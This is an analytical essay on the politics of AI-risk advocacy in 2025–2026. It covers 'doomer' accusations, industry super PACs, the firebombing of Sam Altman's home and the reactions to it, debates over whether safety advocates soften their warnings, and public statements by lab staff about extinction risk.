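Jensen Huang of Nvidia has accused Amodei of believing that only he can build AI safely and so wanting to control the whole industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Fortune, 2025). In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he describes his aim as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic publishes a safety policy and employees at other companies use it to push for something similar. Huang has a commercial reason to doubt him, because Amodei wants export controls on the advanced chips that Nvidia sells. If officials think Amodei's fears are a bid for market power, they can ignore his case for the controls.

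David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar, made a similar accusation in October 2025 in response to Jack Clark's essay about the child in the dark bedroom. He wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He has also blamed what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This explanation helps opponents of regulation, because politicians have less reason to treat the public's dislike as a response to lost jobs or noisy data centres if a well-funded campaign has manufactured it.

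Sacks has since started a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as others in the industry had already done. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call the AI safety community "doomers" who hold back American progress and promote rules that would favour Anthropic. One network, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Wright (2026) writes in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the network $50 million, and that it backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and opposes congressional candidates who support regulation.

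The "doomer" label is useful to opponents of candidates with moderate proposals. Surveys suggest that most Americans support government rules for AI, so it is harder to attack a candidate for wanting mandatory incident reports than to call her an ally of people who think the world is ending.

The super PACs use "doomer" to accuse safety advocates both of being fanatics and of serving Anthropic's business interests, two charges that are hard to reconcile. Amodei's attacks on "quasi-religious" thinking answer only the first. The second has some basis, because the safety movement's most influential donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. But those investments don't show that the company and the campaigners want the same rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm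 to help AI companies. He was more worried that many of them were "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

Some officials also seem to lump AI safety figures together. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against, as the Trump administration does. She blamed the money going into both camps. An official who thinks this way won't distinguish between Toner and Soares.

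### Did alarming voices cause the backlash?

Amodei's argument for avoiding doomerism depends on his claim that the sensational voices of 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable. He adds that the issue became "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked", and that by 2025 AI's opportunities were driving political decisions more than its risks. If he is right, moderates who don't distance themselves from such voices will suffer for it. Mowshowitz rejects this account, which he reads as blaming the backlash on people being too pessimistic, and considers Amodei's use of "doomerism" a slur or at least an ad hominem attack.

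Amodei presents the rise of the sensational voices as his "impression" and gives no evidence that they caused what followed. He uses "backlash" in the main text to mean a reaction against talk of AI risk, but in a footnote to mean the public's hostility to AI itself. That hostility gives him hope that people will eventually agree on how to address the risks.

The second kind of backlash is easy to find. An NBC News poll cited by Fortune (2026) found that 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. The public debate hasn't split neatly by party either. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out to the Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed the same declaration on AI policy. If alarming voices had discredited the whole subject, the public should be more relaxed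 about AI. Amodei's claim therefore fits policymakers better than voters. In its favor, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their worries about AI. But they might do that anyway if they were more afraid of losing their jobs.

Amodei ends his essay with a rival explanation, that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and that so much money makes even the simplest measures hard to put in place. If so, politer campaigners would have met much the same resistance. The super PACs' opposition to modest state laws, as well as to a halt, supports this explanation. But Leading the Future only appeared in 2025, when much of the change Amodei describes had already happened, so its spending can't have started that change. Money and tone may work together, because an advertising campaign against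 "doomers" is more persuasive if some people really have said wild things.

Competition with China would also make politicians reluctant to restrain American companies. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, used this argument in a January 2026 agenda that says the United States "must continue to outcompete China". Competition is a serious argument against slowing down but a weak one against incident reports, which take little of a developer's time. If Congress goes years without requiring either, competition with China can't be the whole reason.

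The change of administration fits the timing better. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025, and he took advice on AI from technology investors such as Sacks. But the British government, under a Labour prime minister, dropped "Safety" from its institute's name the following month, so either the shift was broader or London was following Washington.

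Finally, politicians may have relaxed because the disasters people warned about in 2023 hadn't happened. If so, their concern should return when AI does something alarming, and the events of 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, including every major operating system. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and gave "a new chapter in AI capabilities" as the reason. Five months earlier, he had been blaming doomers for violence. A company may have its own reasons to want a national law it can help write, but his change of position suggests that the gridlock was less fixed than Amodei thought.

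Each explanation predicts something different, so evidence could separate them.

| Explanation | What to compare | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming voices | Officials who heard the 2023–24 warnings often and officials who hardly heard them | The first group turned against safeguards earlier and gave the tone as a reason in private |
| Industry money | Legislators from the same party with and without super PAC spending in their races | Positions change after the spending, even on bills that don't mention extinction |
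| Competition with China | Votes on disclosure rules and votes on limits to the pace of development | Opposition is mostly to limits on pace, and grows after Chinese advances |
| Change of administration | American and foreign policy around January 2025 | A sharp break in the United States and little change elsewhere |
| No visible harm | Support for safeguards before and after serious incidents | Support rises after incidents, whatever tone advocates use |

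Researchers could also send legislative aides the same audit bill with one of two cover letters, one warning of extinction and the other discussing fraud and cyberattacks. That would directly test how alarming language affects the aides, though it wouldn't show how much such language mattered in 2023.

Amodei may well be right that some warnings put officials off. His word "inevitable" is much harder to defend, because he doesn't separate the effect of those warnings from the effects of at least four other things that changed or persisted over the same period. If money or the election was the main cause, moderates who disown Yudkowsky are addressing a minor one.

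### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about an hour later. Nobody was hurt. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that, according to the authorities, he hit the glass doors with a chair, told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside, and carried a document that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction".

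The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home faces federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm, and San Francisco's district attorney said she would also charge him with attempted murder, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that his public defender said the defendant had been in a mental health crisis and called the case a "property crime, at best". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set a date in July for his preliminary hearing, so the case had not yet gone to trial.

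The attack is the hardest case for moderates because the suspect reportedly acted on a fear that many of them share in a weaker form. They can easily condemn the violence, but it is harder for them to say that the suspect's beliefs about AI have nothing to do with their own.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirms that Moreno-Gama had also joined the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group says that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI, a separate group that protests outside AI companies, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking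 about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him it would.

PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", said he had never held a role or attended an event, and banned him from the server. It also argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people without one may act alone. That is plausible, but this case is poor evidence either way. He had found two peaceful groups and neither stopped him, though one did reject talk of violence.

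Moderates often treat PauseAI as the extreme wing, but it has spent years distancing itself from people further out, starting well before the attack. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, told Goldman that she had expelled the two founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law in protests. Stop AI says it removed both of them in 2025 and is committed to nonviolence. Commentators still called the suspect a "PauseAI activist".

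### Who blamed whom

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". He also said that condemning the attack was not enough and called it "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*. Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whose newsletter opposes alarm about AI, said no one should be surprised when people who insist extinction is imminent drive someone to extreme action. The headline on Lozano and Oyekanmi's article called the alleged firebomber an "AI doomer", and the super PACs also use "doomer" for people who want audits.

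Krishnan's argument has no threshold below which an estimate of catastrophe is harmless. If believing that AI will probably kill everyone leads logically to violence, believing there is a 25% chance of disaster should lead partway there. Some people on X replied that AI executives had given similar warnings, and Feiner points out that OpenAI's founders had. Amodei would have trouble explaining why Krishnan's reasoning should apply only to Yudkowsky.

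Not everyone in the industry agreed with Krishnan. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping "all AI critics together as 'doomers'". He later said Lehane's full remarks had given him a better impression. Altman first complained about an "incendiary" article, apparently a long New Yorker investigation of him, then withdrew the word. He also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everyone to calm their rhetoric and tactics. Although he had more reason than anyone to be angry, he didn't blame doomers in those remarks.

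The safety groups that spoke out condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home, but they disagreed about what else they owed the public. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it was wrong to blame the safety community. But he accepted that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and said preventing this took constant effort.

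In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz asked people worried about AI to stop calling developers murderers, to stop saying that the labs had brought violence on themselves, and to be much slower to accuse opponents of bad faith. He thought PauseAI should take the effects of its rhetoric more seriously. But he defended anyone's right to state a p(doom), or to say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because those are claims about cause and effect and don't call anybody evil. Moderates could use the same distinction to object to "murderer" without ridiculing a forecast.

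The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had already made a similar distinction. It parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. The center objected to his remarks about the labs and could still warn about extinction itself.

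Mowshowitz also collected posts from people who used the attack against anyone worried about extinction. Some argued that a person who really believed in the danger would use violence, so the belief itself was a threat. Others said that people who condemned violence couldn't really believe their own warnings. People who give high estimates therefore look dangerous to some critics and insincere to others, and no statement would satisfy both.

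In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) replies that both kinds misunderstand how AI development works. If one executive quit or one company closed, he argues, others would buy the same chips and hire the same researchers. Stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity; it would only delay everyone's death slightly. Only a law that applied everywhere could help, and attacks make such a law less likely because they scare and offend the public. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however certain the diagnosis is. Soares made the same point: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

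This answers Krishnan's claim that violence follows logically from the belief. It doesn't settle whether frightening language makes violence more likely in practice, because a desperate or ill person may not consider the economics of chip supply. Tech Policy Press published an argument that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, with the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, as an example. Transformer's article makes the opposite case with climate change, where decades of dire warnings led to few attacks on oil executives. Neither comparison does much to explain why a single suspect might have done what the authorities allege.

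Yudkowsky's opponents also oversimplify his position. In 2023 he wrote that governments enforcing a treaty should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics often quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters". Readers may still find the actual proposal alarming, but it concerns states enforcing a law, which is very different from an individual carrying out a violent attack.

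Wright suggests that people looking for causes should give the industry's influence as much attention as Yudkowsky's arguments. He thinks some people become desperate because rich opponents of regulation seem to have closed off the normal political routes. He holds neither Brockman nor Yudkowsky morally responsible, and he admits he is speculating about what the suspect was thinking.

Other incidents suggest that anger at AI extends well beyond people who expect extinction. Days before the firebombing of Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Transformer describes Instagram users, many posting under their full names, who joked about the firebombing and asked where to donate to a bail fund. People who worked on AI safety had quickly condemned the attack.

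### What polls could show

The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. He said the wider movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, feared that such attacks would make a mostly peaceful movement look bad. The attacks could have both effects, on different parts of the audience.

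Nobody seems to have polled people about AI safety groups using the same questions before and after the attack. Earlier surveys give only a rough baseline. Stanford's AI Index, cited by Fortune (2026), found that 64% of Americans were nervous about AI products in 2025, compared with 52% of people across the countries surveyed. Those figures measure feelings about the technology, and someone who is nervous about AI may still dislike the people who campaign against it.

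Even a good comparison would have trouble isolating the attack's effect, because the news about Mythos and the New Yorker's article on Altman both came out within days of it, and either could have changed people's views of AI companies. A pollster could partly avoid this problem by randomly choosing which respondents read about the attack before answering. The same survey could ask whether a group that wants a worldwide halt and a researcher who wants outside audits belong to the same movement. The share who said yes would be a first estimate of L.

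## Whether softened statements concede ground

Some advocates with high catastrophe estimates think moderates make matters worse when they sound milder to avoid being called doomers. When the people who know most about AI calmly ask for incident reports, legislators may conclude that AI is a problem incident reports can handle.

### The charge

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urged people who work on AI policy to state their real beliefs "loudly and often". He described a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remarks were along the lines that future AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied with the worry that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years.

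Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California AI bill. He advised friends who were drafting it to be explicit about extinction and to ask for powers that matched the danger. The bill they produced was much milder, the legislature weakened it further, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described AI regulation as helping China or established technology companies, and evidently didn't realize that anyone was trying to prevent extinction. He thought the bill had encouraged this mistake, because people who expect everyone to die don't normally ask for annual safety reports, and listeners find the mismatch "fishy".

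A legislator could reasonably make the inference he fears. Suppose she can't judge the technology herself and thinks an adviser is equally likely to be gravely worried or only slightly worried. She assumes that three in four slightly worried advisers would ask only for annual reports, but that one in four gravely worried advisers would. If the adviser asks only for annual reports, her estimate of the chance that he is gravely worried falls from 50% to 25%. The adviser has said nothing false, but she doesn't know how many worried people ask for whatever they think they can get.

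SB 1047 is weak evidence that this happened, and Soares partly accepts that. He says he and his friend each interpreted the veto to fit what they already believed. He also understates the bill's demands, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to penalties. When a reader asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting a stronger one, Soares recalled saying at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he added that this memory could be hindsight. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, which is different from finding its demands suspiciously small.

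Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, had made a harsher version of the charge in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023). They say they had heard too many people in AI safety reason that stopping AI progress would be best but that nobody will agree to it. These people would therefore ask for something feasible and keep quiet about the rest, because sounding extreme would make others stop listening to them. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, and "lying for personal gain" when people do it to keep their influence.

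Leahy and Alfour were especially angry about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause when its models reach certain levels of danger. According to them, Amodei used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme form of an extreme position, and people who wanted to keep building cited the moderates' support for such policies whenever the two asked for a halt. This concedes ground more concretely than what Soares describes, since an opponent only has to point out that respected safety researchers think development can continue.

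Leahy and Alfour chose a poor target when they accused Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of scaling policies, of "the loudest silence". Christiano had published a 22% probability of an AI takeover in April 2023, and around the time of their post he wrote that an enforced global pause would reduce the risk further than scaling policies could. Leahy and Alfour have a better case when they complain that worried people give more prominence to their milder beliefs, because a legislator who hears about a scaling policy in a meeting is unlikely to go looking for a blog post.

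### Sincere moderation, silence and falsification

Soares accepts that people who sincerely hold a low estimate concede nothing by stating it. He calls it cowardly to say that AI risk deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is very small, but only when the speaker believes the danger is substantial. One reader who rejects the thesis of Soares's book still agreed with his advice about how to speak. People who think only that the threat is real and that society should do more about it can also say so without embarrassment.

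Silence is harder to judge. Toner announced that she was leaving out p(doom), while the British institute gives no figure. Neither has stated a false belief, and a legislator who wants to know can ask. Alfour, in *On lies and liars*, counts omissions as lies when they predictably leave people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. By that definition, if two institutes published identical reports, only one whose staff privately expected a catastrophe would be lying, so outsiders can't apply the test without already knowing what the staff believe.

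Asking for a second-best policy isn't dishonest either, unless the person asking denies preferring another one. A reader of the 2023 post compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it might pass.

The charge of conceding ground fits best when a person's public words are milder than his private belief, as when someone who expects a catastrophe tells a committee that AI poses risks "in some unlikely but extreme cases". The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's private view in public because of social or professional pressure.

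Most of the evidence that AI moderates understate their views in public comes from private conversations that others can't check. Leahy and Alfour say many heads of AI companies admit privately that progress should stop in a saner world, but they name none of them. Soares says that members of Congress praised his book in private and that none would endorse it publicly, though declining to endorse a book is closer to staying silent than to misrepresenting one's views. Confidential surveys offer a partial check, because AI researchers who were hiding a near certainty of doom could have revealed it there. The median answer on extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. But the respondents were people who publish technical papers, and Soares is mainly accusing people who work on policy.

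Researchers could use a list experiment to estimate how many policy staff hide their views. Half the staff would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, that AI development should stop. If the average count was 2.1 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, about half the staff would agree with the fifth statement, and no one would have had to admit it. The gap between that share and the share who say so under their own names would give a first estimate of how many hide this view.

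### How private worry stays private

In Kuran's account, a person who disagrees with the accepted view weighs the discomfort of misrepresenting herself against the penalty for speaking out. The penalty shrinks as more people speak, because critics can't easily punish or ridicule a crowd. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will. Kuran built on work by the sociologist Mark Granovetter and used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents.

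Suppose ten insiders at AI companies and policy institutes all privately think the danger is grave. One will speak once one other person has, another once two others have, and so on up to an insider who waits for ten. Nobody starts, because even the boldest is waiting for someone else. Then one outsider speaks, and the boldest insider joins in. That makes two speakers, so the insider who was waiting for two speaks as well, and so on until all ten have spoken.

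If the insider who would have spoken after three others is slightly more nervous and waits for four, while everyone else stays the same, only three people speak. The outsider goes first and the two boldest insiders follow, but the rest each need at least four people to speak before them.

| Thresholds of the ten insiders | Insiders who speak with no outsider | With one outsider | With two outsiders |
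|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The two groups hold the same opinions about AI and look the same until someone speaks. So a disavowal could do a lot of harm without changing anyone's mind about the technology. If an executive calls frightened people quasi-religious, and one nervous employee decides to wait until a few more people have spoken, seven others may stay quiet as well. Jack Clark's essay about his own fear could have the opposite effect. Alfour describes much the same mechanism without citing Kuran. He writes that people's true opinions about superintelligence aren't common knowledge, and that each frank insider makes it easier for others to agree about the risks. Two Anthropic researchers warned about these risks in September 2026, and Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic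 researchers warn* (2026) reports growing alarm among politicians of both parties.

The threshold model is easy to abuse, because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance and anyone can invent a set that fits the outcome. It also assumes that insiders are hiding their worry. Insiders who sincerely thought the risk was small would be just as quiet as frightened ones, and an outsider's warning wouldn't prompt them to speak out. Yudkowsky has been warning people for about two decades, so if one outside speaker could start a cascade, it should have begun long ago. Perhaps insiders count only people they regard as colleagues, or perhaps a speaker with a bad reputation raises their thresholds.

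Pressure can also work in the other direction. Someone at an organisation founded to prevent extinction may come to think the danger is overblown and find that awkward to admit to colleagues. Yudkowsky's complaint that moderates select one another for agreeable views applies to any group with strong shared opinions, including his own.

### How audiences respond to blunt warnings

Soares cites the early endorsements of his book as evidence that people are ready for plain speech. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. That is a striking response to a book with such a title. However, most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and praising a book does not commit anyone to a policy.

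Some critics of extinction warnings fear that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that they would differ in content but not tone.

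The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they read.

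This removes one argument for softening, at least over the few minutes the experiments covered. It is little evidence for or against Soares's claim, because no participant heard the same speaker give both a blunt warning and a mild one. The second experiment also asked about support for AI governance, but the article focuses on how capable people thought AI was and how likely and serious they thought the various outcomes were.

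A message can raise concern without getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups.

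Because respondents had to choose between messages, the method measures only relative appeal, and a message could finish last while still persuading many people. It also compared topics rather than degrees of frankness. Several of the researchers work in advocacy or communications, and they recommend that people who fear extinction campaign on something more palatable, the practice Soares objects to most. Talking about children's safety isn't a lie, since the harm is real, but a politician who later learns what the campaigners were really afraid of may suspect that they left out other things too.

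The evidence from Soares's own audiences looks better for him at first. On March 11, 2026, he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's answers before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The main question was how likely human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment would be if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, whose before and after answers they could match.

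That jump is partly due to the answer format. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

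Kestin and Soares acknowledge the limits of their survey. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their estimates were already far above those of AI researchers, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. No second audience heard a gentler talk, so the survey can't show that bluntness persuaded anyone. An hour with an articulate moderate might have moved the newcomers just as far. No one checked whether the change lasted.

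### Legislators who signed

Some evidence comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence and briefs legislators directly. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, says that when the group first showed its statement to parliamentary staff and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. She admits in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) that she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed the statement.

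By May 5, 125 politicians had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that works with ControlAI. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. With a little over 160 meetings, that suggests roughly 80 signatures came from briefings and the rest came without one.

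These figures refute a confident prediction about what politicians would publicly endorse, and moderates have often relied on similar predictions. The figures don't show that blunt statements work better than mild ones, because nobody took a milder statement to a similar group of politicians with the same effort. Politicians who agree to meet about superintelligence are also probably more receptive than those who ignore the request.

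The statement attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. The signatories themselves say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They also praise specialised AI for its benefits to growth and medicine, and ask for binding regulation that the government had already promised. The statement gives no probability of extinction and does not call for a ban. A moderate could sign most of it, so it is better evidence that legislators will accept the word "extinction" than that they accept Soares's forecast.

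ControlAI's statement is also slightly awkward for Soares's argument that a grave warning seems fishy when it comes with a modest request. The statement paired a warning of extinction with a fairly modest call for binding regulation, and many politicians signed it. Soares could answer that binding regulation is much more than an annual report, or that the statement was only a first step. An experiment could test his argument by giving people either a grave or a mild warning, followed by a request for either annual reports or a worldwide halt. If Soares is right, people should find the grave warning less believable when it comes with the request for reports.

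ControlAI did ask for more later. It drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called a ban the wrong approach. Seventy legislators is a lot for a demand this drastic, but ministers could ignore them with few consequences.

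### What moderates say in reply

Some moderates worry about what happens if a frightening warning doesn't come true. Suppose a legislator gives equal credence to two advisers, one who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 59% under the first estimate and 95% under the second, so after five such years her credence in the first adviser should fall from 50% to about 38%. That drop is modest, but real audiences may lose more confidence. They may also forget that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so years without a catastrophe before then are hardly evidence against it.

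Soares thinks speaking mildly also hurts credibility. An adviser who spends a year discussing only AI and bioweapons, then says that everyone is on course to die, will have to explain why he didn't mention it before. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

Moderates also fear losing access. Leahy and Alfour report that safety researchers keep quiet to stay on good terms with AI companies and seem reasonable to politicians. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office while openly warning of extinction, which weakens the argument as it applies to politicians. This isn't evidence about companies, which have more reason than a backbench MP to avoid people who want to close them down. Shlegeris's solution is to be blunt with company staff in private. Alfour distrusts this because the listener can't know what the speaker tells everyone else, and the speaker faces no public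 consequences for what they say in private.

Another reply is that frightening people makes them give up. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which people respond to reminders of death by avoiding or rejecting the message. García Martínez encountered a milder version of this problem when a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said it was possible to go home very aware and still not know what to do. García Martínez now brings up practical next steps much earlier in her briefings. That may counter fatalism better than a lower estimate would, because a legislator who is told that nothing can be done has no more reason to act on a 5% risk than on a higher one.

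The hardest reply for Soares to answer comes from moderates who sincerely hold their softer views. One reader, writing from what he called the "25% perspective", said he couldn't honestly tell people that AI development is ridiculous and should stop. He thought a movement to stop it could make many possible futures much worse, and he compared it to the Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to go but less sure what would replace it. Another reader objected that people like him often wish AI development would stop, yet give outsiders the impression that stopping is naive. The first reader admitted that he had sometimes done this. He still wouldn't join a general call to stop, but he was trying to say more consistently that he wished people just wouldn't build it.

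## Anthropic and OpenAI staff speak openly about extinction risk, September 2026

In September 2026, employees of AI companies began speaking about extinction risk publicly and under their own names. Soares had accused insiders of doing so only in private. Within a week, Dario Amodei was calling for slower progress on AI, an idea he had dismissed as untenable in January.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

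Some staff had spoken up earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. On Sunday, September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own improved successors. He called racing toward that point risky, and favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might apply to every company. He wasn't asking anyone to stop, because he argued that developers need more powerful AI to make later systems safe.

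Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. His claims most relevant to moderates were that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", as Axios quotes him, and that he heard the same people express fear in private.

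Coxon named none of these people, so outsiders can't compare their private words with their public ones. He had also moved to Anthropic only that summer, although he had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. Amodei had publicly stated his 25% estimate a year earlier, so Coxon's description doesn't fit Amodei's numbers very well, though it may fit his tone better.

Evan Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, said, speaking only for himself, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards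 better behavior".

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a mild public statement from an executive is a poor guide to what the company's leaders think. But he didn't cite a survey, and senior employees may be more worried partly because they joined earlier, when a small company founded on safety would have attracted unusually worried recruits.

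*I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), lists several more replies. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Pachocki wrote, "This is a time that calls for extreme caution." Two members of OpenAI's safety staff said, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down.

By September 13 Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, with a similar complaint, had reached 6 million. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had already given similar warnings. In paddo's view, people paid attention this time because serving staff confirmed the warning instead of keeping quiet. The writer Cal Newport, a critic of Anthropic, also found the staff replies more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Former employees had made such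 claims before, and he remembered an OpenAI engineer who in 2023 was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

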